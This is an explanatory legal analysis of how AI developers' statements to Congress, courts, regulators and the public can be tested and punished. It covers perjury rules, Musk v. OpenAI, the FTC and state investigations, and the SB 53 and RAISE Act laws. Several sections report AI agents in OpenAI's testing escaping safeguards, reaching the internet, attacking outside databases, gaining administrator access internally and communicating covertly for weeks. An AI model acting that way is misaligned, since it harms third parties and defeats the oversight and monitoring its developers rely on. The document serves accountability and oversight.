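Congress cannot bring these cases itself. It can only send the Justice Department a criminal referral, a letter setting out evidence of a possible crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Criminal Referrals by Congress* (2022) explains that any individual member can send one, almost no rules govern them, and the department is free to ignore them. A referral can still matter if it contains new evidence or creates public pressure.

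### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

The most disputed answer an AI executive has given Congress was about money. On 16 May 2023, Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee and proposed that the government license the most powerful AI models. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such a scheme, and Altman said he loved his current job.

AIChief's *Sam Altman*, which retells a TechCrunch report, gives the rest of the exchange. Kennedy asked, "You make a lot of money, do you?" Altman replied, "No, I'm paid enough for health insurance, I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him, "You need a lawyer."

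Altman did have an indirect interest. He was a limited partner (a passive investor) in a fund that had a stake in OpenAI. The fund was run by Y Combinator, a startup investor he had once led. When Elon Musk's lawyer raised this at a trial in May 2026, Altman agreed that he had not mentioned it to the Senate. He said that people understand what it means to be "a passive owner of many venture funds", and the lawyer asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor.

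Altman was under oath, so the perjury law applied, but prosecutors would struggle to show that his answer was false. He owned part of a fund that owned part of OpenAI, but he had no "equity in OpenAI" in the usual sense of the phrase. Many listeners would have understood him to mean that he had no financial stake at all, but he only implied that, and the *Bronston* ruling protects witnesses from prosecution over what they imply. Kennedy could have settled the matter by asking, "Do you have any financial interest in OpenAI, direct or indirect?"

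Prosecutors would also have to prove that Altman did not believe what he said. He had run Y Combinator and surely understood how its funds worked, so he would have trouble claiming that he did not know about the interest. But he could have known about it without thinking that it counted as equity. OpenAI later disclosed the interest on its website, describing the fund's investment as small, which makes a plan to hide it less likely.

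Materiality would be the easiest element to prove. Altman was advising senators on how to regulate his own industry, and whether he stood to profit could have influenced how they weighed his advice.

A false-statements charge would fail for the same reason as a perjury charge, even if the hearing counted as a "review". An obstruction charge would cover a misleading answer, but a brief reply to a half-joking question is weak evidence of an improper purpose. Prosecutors have not charged Altman over the answer, and the usual five-year limit for bringing charges expires in May 2028. If he had written the same sentence in a prospectus, investors could have sued over the half-truth.

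### What Congress has heard about safety

Most of what AI executives have told Congress about safety is forecast or opinion. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the same Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies release their models. That is hard to reconcile with the licences he had proposed two years earlier, but changing his mind would not make either statement a lie.

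Claims about a company's own testing are rarer and easier to check. Altman told the 2023 hearing that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, including with outside experts. Dated test records could prove or disprove that.

Lawmakers have asked for much more detail in 2026, mostly by letter. On 8 May the chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), James Comer, wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest. One example was a proposal that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million. Comer asked for a briefing and for documents going back to 2015, with a deadline of 22 May, but he did not ask about safety. The committee does not appear to have published any findings.

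The House cybersecurity subcommittee's letter in August addressed the monitoring claim much more directly. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, and senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, asked how OpenAI's models had got round the company's safeguards and why it had not noticed sooner. MLex quotes them as questioning "the rigor with which OpenAI secures and monitors its testing environments". Neither side seems to have made OpenAI's answers public. If the company gave a briefing, the false-statements law probably covered it, because the subcommittee's leaders had jointly requested it on a subject within the subcommittee's remit.

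In September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate homeland security subcommittee, opened his own investigation. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue* (2026) reports that he cited "new, disturbing evidence", and TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that he asked Altman 16 questions. Hawley held a hearing on 30 September. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) quotes Hawley as saying that Altman declined an invitation to testify.

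An executive can legally decline an invitation to testify, which avoids any risk of perjury. Hawley's subcommittee would need a subpoena to make Altman appear. Crowell & Moring's *The Risky Fifth* (2026) describes a July ruling on the former head of a bankrupt hospital company, who had ignored a Senate committee's subpoena. The federal appeals court in Washington held that witnesses must appear to invoke their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves. Companies have no such right, so OpenAI could not use it to withhold its test logs.

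In October, twenty House Democrats urged Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep one of OpenAI's models paused until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Unless the representatives were acting for a committee, OpenAI could probably answer them falsely without breaking the false-statements law, as it could have with the five senators in 2024.

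### Two referrals and an election

Two criminal referrals from the summer of 2026 show how much depends on who sends them. On 22 July Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, referred Jack Smith, the special counsel who had twice prosecuted Trump. According to Tucker (2026), in *Rep. Jim Jordan refers Jack Smith for possible prosecution*, Smith was asked in a deposition the previous December whether the phone records he requested from senators included the content of calls or text messages, and he said no. Jordan later learned that Smith's team had obtained lawmakers' text messages through a separate subpoena to the National Archives.

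Jordan argued that a half-truth can be a false statement. Smith's lawyers called his answers "unimpeachably truthful" because the questions were about phone records, which contained no messages. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, added that Republicans had never asked about the National Archives. On these facts Smith has a strong defence under *Bronston*. The Justice Department still said it would "investigate all evidence of criminal conduct".

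Two weeks later, two Democrats on the House Science Committee referred the energy secretary, Chris Wright. His department had cancelled more than $7.5 billion in awards, mostly in states that had voted against Trump. At a hearing in June, a member asked whether grant decisions should depend in any way on how a state had voted. "They shouldn't, and they weren't", Wright replied. But according to the referral (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026), his department's lawyers had already signed a court document conceding that it chose which grants to cancel "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state".

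Wright said in his defence at the hearing that an earlier court ruling was only about which cancellations to announce at the time, and that someone outside his department had made that choice. The court document refers to the grants included in one batch of notices, which gives his distinction some support. Prosecutors would also have to prove that he knew what his lawyers had signed. The Democrats argue that he either knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

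Even so, the case against Wright looks stronger than the case against Smith, because Wright gave a flat denial that his own department's lawyers had contradicted in writing. Both referrals went to the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, who defended Trump in the cases Smith brought and serves in the same administration as Wright. Neither referral appears to have led to charges so far.

Judges have blocked some of the department's cases and investigations. A court dismissed an indictment of former FBI director James Comey over his Senate testimony because a prosecutor had been improperly appointed, and the government has appealed. In March 2026 another judge blocked subpoenas to the Federal Reserve's chairman, Jerome Powell. According to Farella Braun + Martel, the judge could find no reason to suspect Powell of lying except that "he testified at a hearing". In November a magistrate judge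 threw out a complaint against two former FBI officials for lack of probable cause, though The Dispute Index's *Floris and Benavides* (2026) notes that prosecutors can still seek an indictment.

These cases suggest that witnesses the administration dislikes now run a higher risk of investigation, but not necessarily of conviction. That could matter to Anthropic, which is still fighting the administration in court over the Pentagon's use of its models. Its executives might reasonably worry more about giving a clumsy answer than executives at a company on good terms with the White House would.

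Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026 and will take over the House's committees in January. Members who could only write letters this year will be able to issue subpoenas, call hearings and put witnesses under oath. The House's current inquiries end with this Congress, so the new chairs will have to decide whether to renew Comer's questions about Altman's investments and the cybersecurity subcommittee's questions about the July attack. Both parties have shown interest in OpenAI, so the attack has a good chance of staying on the agenda.

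Trump's appointees will run the Justice Department until January 2029 regardless of the election, and they can ignore a Democratic referral of anyone they want to protect. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so the next administration will still have time to charge an executive who lies to a House committee in 2027.

### The monitoring claim before a committee

Suppose a developer's chief executive makes the monitoring claim under oath to a House subcommittee, after an engineer had emailed the executive in May to say that agents were reaching the open internet, and the executive had replied. Prosecutors would have a much better case than they had against the tobacco executives. The claim contains no "I believe", and the words "all" and "constant" make it hard to read as literally true. It is also clearly material if the subcommittee is considering whether to regulate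 such tests.

Without the email and the reply, the case might fail. An executive who repeats what the staff have written, and believes it, has not committed any of the three crimes. Severe recklessness, which can be enough for securities fraud, is not enough for these crimes. Prosecutors would need evidence that the executive deliberately avoided learning the truth, such as an instruction to stop sending incident reports to the executive.

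If the executive made the claim in an unsworn briefing to the subcommittee's staff, the executive could not be charged with perjury but could still be charged with the other two crimes. Correcting a knowing lie later would not undo the crime, because the false-statements law has no exception for people who withdraw what they said. If the executive had believed the claim and learned the truth a week later, making the claim would not have been a crime, and promptly correcting the record would help to prove that.

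A well-advised executive would probably never say the sentence. The executive could say "We take monitoring very seriously" instead, and no prosecutor could build a case on it. The subcommittee's best response would be to send written questions and require sworn answers. It could ask how many tests since January had a route to the open internet, during which hours nobody was watching, and on what date the chief executive first heard of an escape. The company's lawyers would draft the replies carefully, but such specific questions would make it much harder to give an answer that was both literally true and misleading.

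## What have court testimony and official demands for information brought out?

Members of Congress can ask precise questions only if they already know roughly what happened. Lawyers in a lawsuit have an easier job because they can read a company's emails before questioning the people who wrote them. Prosecutors occasionally punish someone for lying under oath, but far more often the threat of punishment gets lawyers and officials facts that the company would not have volunteered. Those facts can be useful even if nobody has lied.

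### How to force an answer

Each side in a civil lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other (document discovery) and question witnesses in depositions. A deposition in a federal case can normally last up to seven hours. The witness usually has to answer even if their lawyer objects, unless the question asks for privileged information such as legal advice.

A litigant can also depose the company itself. The company must then choose someone to testify for it on a list of topics and prepare that person with the information it can reasonably find. This would be especially useful for testing the monitoring claim. The engineer who saw the alerts and the employee who wrote "constant monitoring" might each honestly know only part of what happened, but the company's representative would have to learn what both of them knew. The answers could show when nobody was monitoring and who had heard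 about it, though they might not prove that anyone meant to deceive.

Officials can demand information before they sue anyone. State attorneys general issue subpoenas, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, issues civil investigative demands for documents, written answers or testimony. In 1950 the Supreme Court held that the FTC may demand information to check that a company is obeying the law, even without evidence of wrongdoing.

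| Tool | Penalty for a knowingly false response | What happens if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Up to five years in prison for perjury in a federal case, or four in a California case | A judge can order answers, then punish defiance as contempt |
| Document discovery | Up to 20 years for corruptly falsifying or destroying documents in a federal case | A judge can impose costs, tell jurors to assume the worst or, in extreme cases, rule against the company |
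| State subpoena | Perjury if the answer is under oath; other penalties vary by state | The state must ask a court to enforce it |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Up to five years for perjury or a false statement; up to 20 for falsifying records to obstruct the investigation | The FTC must ask a court to enforce it |

A company that answers an FTC demand for documents must also provide a sworn certificate that it has produced everything the demand covers. Anyone who signs the certificate knowing that the worst incident reports are missing risks a perjury charge, even if every document the company sent is genuine.

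### Musk v. OpenAI

The most revealing lawsuit about an AI developer so far, Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, was mainly about OpenAI's obligations as a charity. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit. He sued in March 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). He alleged that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission and enriched themselves by turning it into a business. He dropped his fraud claims before the trial, which left mainly the claims that the defendants had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped.

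Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the three-week trial in Oakland. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the case, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Field explains that two claims were filed too late and a third failed because one of those two did. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as Fortune (2026) points out. Musk said he would appeal, but the Miami Herald reports that the judge warned this could be difficult because the dispute over timing was factual.

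The evidence about safety mostly concerned the events that led OpenAI's board to remove Altman for a few days in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist and a director, confirmed in an October 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had sent it as a disappearing message because he feared it would leak.

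Sutskever's testimony also made the memo less credible. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of the stories with the people involved. He acknowledged that some of what he had thought he knew was second-hand. This came out only because a hostile lawyer asked him where each accusation came from, so readers of a leaked memo would not have learned it.

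In her own deposition, which the jury watched on video, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. She checked with the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the review. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. Altman testified that he considered himself honest and trustworthy.

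Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also gave recorded testimony. McCauley said the directors had lost confidence that the information they received was good enough to make informed decisions. A former employee, Rosie Campbell, said Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had reviewed it. She didn't think that model was very dangerous, but she worried about the precedent.

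In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed Altman's removal and blamed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so without the lawsuit the public would have had to rely largely on the company's summary. That summary may accurately describe the directors' main motive, but the testimony shows that part of the distrust was about whether Altman had been truthful about safety reviews, which an investor or a regulator would probably have wanted to know.

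Even if Murati's account is right, prosecutors could not charge Altman with perjury for misleading a colleague in private. Her testimony would matter more if OpenAI had told investors that its safety board reviewed every model before release. Investors would then have sworn evidence about how the review worked in practice and what Altman knew about it.

Much of the trial had little to do with safety. Brockman wondered in his private 2017 journal how he could make a billion dollars, and he testified that his stake in OpenAI was now worth nearly $30 billion. Other evidence showed that Musk himself had wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI. Lawyers for Altman and Musk argued over Altman's outside investments, including the indirect interest he had not mentioned to the Senate. The judge discouraged lawyers from debating whether AI might destroy humanity, since the jury did not need to settle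 that to decide who had broken a promise about a charity.

### What OpenAI told California

Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 times it lost control of its agents during testing. California learned the total by asking for it, and the public learned it only in November, from the state's complaint.

The number is hard to interpret because the state has not published a list of the incidents or explained what OpenAI counts as losing control. The total could include both brief, harmless connections to the internet and serious break-ins. At least some were serious. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI's agents accessed or attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. It also says that agents gained administrator-level access to critical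 systems inside OpenAI.

Outsiders found some of this evidence without official demands, in their own records or on the open internet. A letter from several attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites Hugging Face's finding that the intruder had taken more than 17,000 actions. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) describes researchers finding nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. The senator contrasted this with OpenAI's outside review, which covered only one week.

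California says OpenAI obstructed its investigation by refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says that, apart from already public material, it received only redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, with high-level descriptions of selected incidents. If so, it received almost nothing that would show what OpenAI's staff had said to one another before the attack.

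OpenAI does not appear to have answered that accusation in public. Johnson (2026) asked the company for comment but printed no reply in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. According to the subheading of the Wall Street Journal's *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), OpenAI had improved safety since the summer. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that, on the day of the suit, the company also announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. Those changes may be worthwhile, but they don't explain what OpenAI withheld or why.

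There could be an innocent explanation. The state sued less than seven weeks after announcing its subpoena of 30 September, and collecting and reviewing records of more than 80 incidents takes time. OpenAI's lawyers would also have good reason to remove details that could help hackers. But the company had apparently investigated enough to count the incidents, so it should have been able to supply at least a date and a short description of each.

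The lawsuit gives California stronger tools, since it can now request internal messages through discovery and depose an OpenAI representative. If the company resists, the judge already overseeing the case can rule on the dispute. A useful first request might be for the list behind the number 80.

*42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states on 12 June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear with documents and answers, and defined "OpenAI" to include its employees, directors and affiliates. That definition makes it harder for one part of the company to say that another part has the records.

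Republican attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and not punish whistleblowers, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. OpenAI replied that it took their questions seriously. A preservation letter doesn't give officials any documents, but it makes it much harder for a company that later deletes messages to call the deletion routine.

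### The FTC's investigation

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC could use the marketing to establish what the companies had told customers and the incident records to establish what had happened. Investigators examining the monitoring claim would need both sets of documents.

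The FTC followed this on 26 October with demands for testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) cites a spokesperson who said that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the agency. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design. The FTC has not published any answers or accused either company of breaking the law.

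The investigation has a political side. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and Anthropic is fighting the administration in court. In its S-1, the company predicted it would continue to receive disproportionate scrutiny. A selective investigation can still uncover facts, but if an agency questions one developer much harder than its rivals, the public will get a distorted picture of which one is careless.

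Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the FTC demand information from companies across an industry, even when it does not plan to sue any of them. In 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to order seven companies that offer chatbots to explain how they monitored their products and reduced harm, particularly to children. The FTC could use the same power to ask every large developer how often agents had escaped from its tests. Investors could then compare OpenAI's 80 incidents with figures from companies that have not had a public disaster.

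### Cruise's false report

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but its initial reports left out the dragging, according to The Verge's *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).

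In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the charge as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's work. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case under a three-year agreement (Claims Journal, 2024) and could drop the charge if Cruise kept to the terms. NHTSA had separately fined the company $1.5 million.

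These fines were trivial for General Motors. Cruise suffered much more from losing regulators' trust. California suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars, most of Cruise's leaders left, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024). Some of that damage came from the crash itself rather than the false report. An AI developer would have less to fear from a similar false report, because it does not need a licence to test its models.

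Prosecutors could build a criminal case against Cruise around an omission because the company had a duty to describe the crash. AI developers have had few comparable duties, but that may be changing. According to Curi, the Super Intelligence Force announced in October 2026 that AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. If a developer told a federal agency that an AI agent had "briefly accessed an external website" and deliberately left out that the agent had stolen passwords there, prosecutors could probably use the law they used against Cruise. They would still have to prove that someone meant to influence the agency.

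### Sealed, settled or privileged

Most evidence from lawsuits never becomes public. Judges routinely let companies mark documents as confidential during discovery, and outsiders usually see them only if a lawyer files them in court and the judge refuses to seal them. Sutskever's deposition became public because lawyers had filed it. Under federal law, the FTC must also generally keep confidential what companies give it in response to its demands, unless it uses the material in a case. Investors might therefore learn nothing even if Anthropic's executives answered the FTC fully and honestly about every failed test.

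Settlements often end the search for evidence before the most senior people testify. A plaintiff who wants money has little reason to refuse a good offer just so the public can read the defendant's emails. Unlike Musk, most shareholders and former employees could not afford to continue to trial. Officials can get more on the record by insisting on an admission, as prosecutors did with Cruise. The SEC's settlements with Boeing and several AI-washing defendants included no admission.

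Legal privilege protects confidential conversations between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so a developer cannot withhold its test logs by emailing them to a lawyer. It is harder to determine whether privilege covers a report on what went wrong. After hackers stole data on about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank tried to withhold a security firm's report because its lawyers had commissioned it. A federal judge ordered the bank to hand it over in 2020, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. AI companies can reduce the risk of having to disclose such reports by keeping a frank investigation for their lawyers separate from a less candid one for everyone else.

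Private litigants also need a legal claim before they can demand information. Someone who is only worried about an AI company's safety tests has no right to see them. Murati and Sutskever testified because Musk sued over a donation. If a judge had decided at the start that he had sued too late, neither would have had to answer his lawyers' questions.

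## When can a broken voluntary safety commitment be punished?

AI companies have promised to test their models, guard them against theft, publish some of the safety information that outsiders would otherwise need a lawsuit to get and, in some cases, stop work if a model proves too dangerous. These commitments were voluntary when the companies made them, so breaking one may not be illegal. But a company may break the law if it says it is keeping a promise when it isn't. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.

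### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight pledges at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outside experts test models before release, to protect model weights, and to publish reports on what each significant new model could and could not do. Nine more companies joined over the next year. Some of the pledges applied only to models more powerful than any then available. The companies said they meant to keep the pledges until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

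At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release any model whose risk it could not keep below that level. Four more companies signed later.

The best-known frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They name dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the company will use once a model has them. Each company writes its own framework, decides whether a model has one of these abilities, and can change the text.

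### How well have they kept these promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House pledges into a detailed scoring rubric and applied it to all 16 companies that made them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

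The researchers gave credit only for what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security that it never described would have scored zero, so the results may understate how many promises the companies kept. They better measure how many promises an outsider could check. OpenAI's top score, which came before the Hugging Face attack, is a reminder that a company can disclose a lot about its safeguards and still have serious gaps in them.

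Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, twelve had published a framework by late 2025. xAI released a draft in time for the February summit and said it would finish the document within three months, but took about six. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The study graded the content of the frameworks rather than companies' compliance with them, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still score poorly.

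### Three disputed promises

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem over the next four years. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024. One, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%. OpenAI broke up the team and said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had a lot more to do.

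Florida has since made the pledge part of a lawsuit. According to Tokenfeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well*, the state alleges that OpenAI gave safety only 1% to 2% of its computing power. That would not by itself prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, which covered only 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If its total has grown tenfold since then, 20% of the original amount is 2% of what it has now. A plaintiff would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, how much the team received, and whether "over the next four years" allowed the company to provide most of it at the end.

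Anthropic's case is different because the company changed its promise openly. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that with a much weaker commitment to consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful rivals continued, the world could end up less safe. That may well be right, but the same argument applied in 2023, when the company made the original promise, and that promise was only valuable if it bound the company later.

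In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a safety report, then published a short one about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that the first release had been experimental and that it was meeting its public commitments. The White House pledge had referred to "significant" public releases, so Google could argue that an experimental release didn't count.

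### Why promises like these are hard to enforce

A court will usually enforce a promise only if it is part of a contract, or if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. AI companies made the White House and Seoul commitments to governments and the public, and nobody gave anything in return for them. A member of the public would struggle to show that they had acted differently because of Anthropic's promise to pause.

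The wording of these commitments also makes them hard to enforce. A judge cannot easily order a company to keep risks below a level that the company itself sets. In its 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company that follows such a clause complies with its framework even though it does less than most readers would have expected.

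A company that can amend its promise at any time can avoid breaking it by amending it first. Fraud law doesn't help much if the company originally meant to keep the promise, and Anthropic plainly took its policy seriously for more than two years before it dropped its commitment to pause.

A promise is much stronger if a company makes it to an official who can enforce it. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes the agreement that OpenAI signed when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement binds OpenAI to security commitments, including having an internal committee review the safety of each model. OpenAI had a reason to sign because it needed Bonta's approval, but most developers have never needed an attorney general's permission for anything comparable.

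### When a promise becomes a deceptive statement

Consumer law rarely forces a company to keep a promise to the public, but it does forbid misleading customers about what the company is doing now. If a company leaves the promise "We will monitor every test" on its website for a year after it stops monitoring, readers will reasonably but wrongly take it as a description of current practice.

The FTC has treated broken privacy and security assurances this way for decades. In 2020 it accused Zoom, the video-call company, of telling users that end-to-end encryption protected their meetings when Zoom held keys that could unlock them. Under the FTC Act, the agency needs to show only that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, not that anyone meant to deceive them. But it generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind,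 and Zoom paid nothing, though it agreed to improve its security.

In 2002, California's Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the state's consumer laws could apply to Nike's statements about working conditions in its Asian suppliers' factories. Nike had responded to reports of abuse there by claiming in press releases and letters that the workers received fair pay and decent treatment. The court reasoned that Nike was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its shoes. The parties settled before any court decided whether the claims were false. The court rejected an argument similar to one an AI company might make, that its customers buy a chatbot and its internal testing is not part of the product. A safety framework also describes how a company makes its product, and AI developers often present theirs as a reason to trust the company.

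Officials had been preparing to use these laws on AI for some time. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* notes that in February 2025 the national association of attorneys general published an analysis of how existing state laws apply to AI. The analysis identified consumer protection statutes as among the main tools.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports that the state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous content to minors, facilitated violence and made users dependent on it. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists four claims of deceptive and unfair practices, plus claims for negligence, defective products, fraudulent misrepresentation and public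 nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable, which would address the complaint that companies usually pay instead of the people who run them.

Florida law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). In reply, OpenAI pointed to its "industry leading protections and policies", a phrase a court would probably treat as puffery.

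### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, turns part of a voluntary framework into a legal duty. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first US law to regulate frontier model developers.

The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the release of the company's models and their internal use, including the danger that a model will get around the company's oversight.

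SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are further banned from making such statements about whether they are following their framework. Neither ban covers a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and only large developers face penalties, of up to $1 million per violation depending on its severity. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few specified dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human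 oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price, which is usually the only loss that matters in securities law, does not count as property damage.

A developer can still rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These rules would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, but they would stop a company from quietly ignoring a promise still posted on its website.

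Companies can also decide how much of their safety policy this rule covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The duty to follow a framework applies most clearly to the compliance document. A false statement about the voluntary policy could still break the law if it concerned catastrophic risk, but a lawyer has an obvious reason to put cautious promises in the compliance document and ambitious ones in the voluntary policy.

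An early dispute showed how much depends on the wording of a commitment. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. OpenAI had rated its new coding model as highly capable at hacking, and the group said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required protections against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. California does not appear to have penalised OpenAI.

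### New York and the federal government

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers covered | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
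| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator |

Both laws require a published framework and forbid misleading statements about it. The bill New York's legislature originally passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Hochul's changes removed that ban, so New York, like California, mostly holds developers to standards they write themselves.

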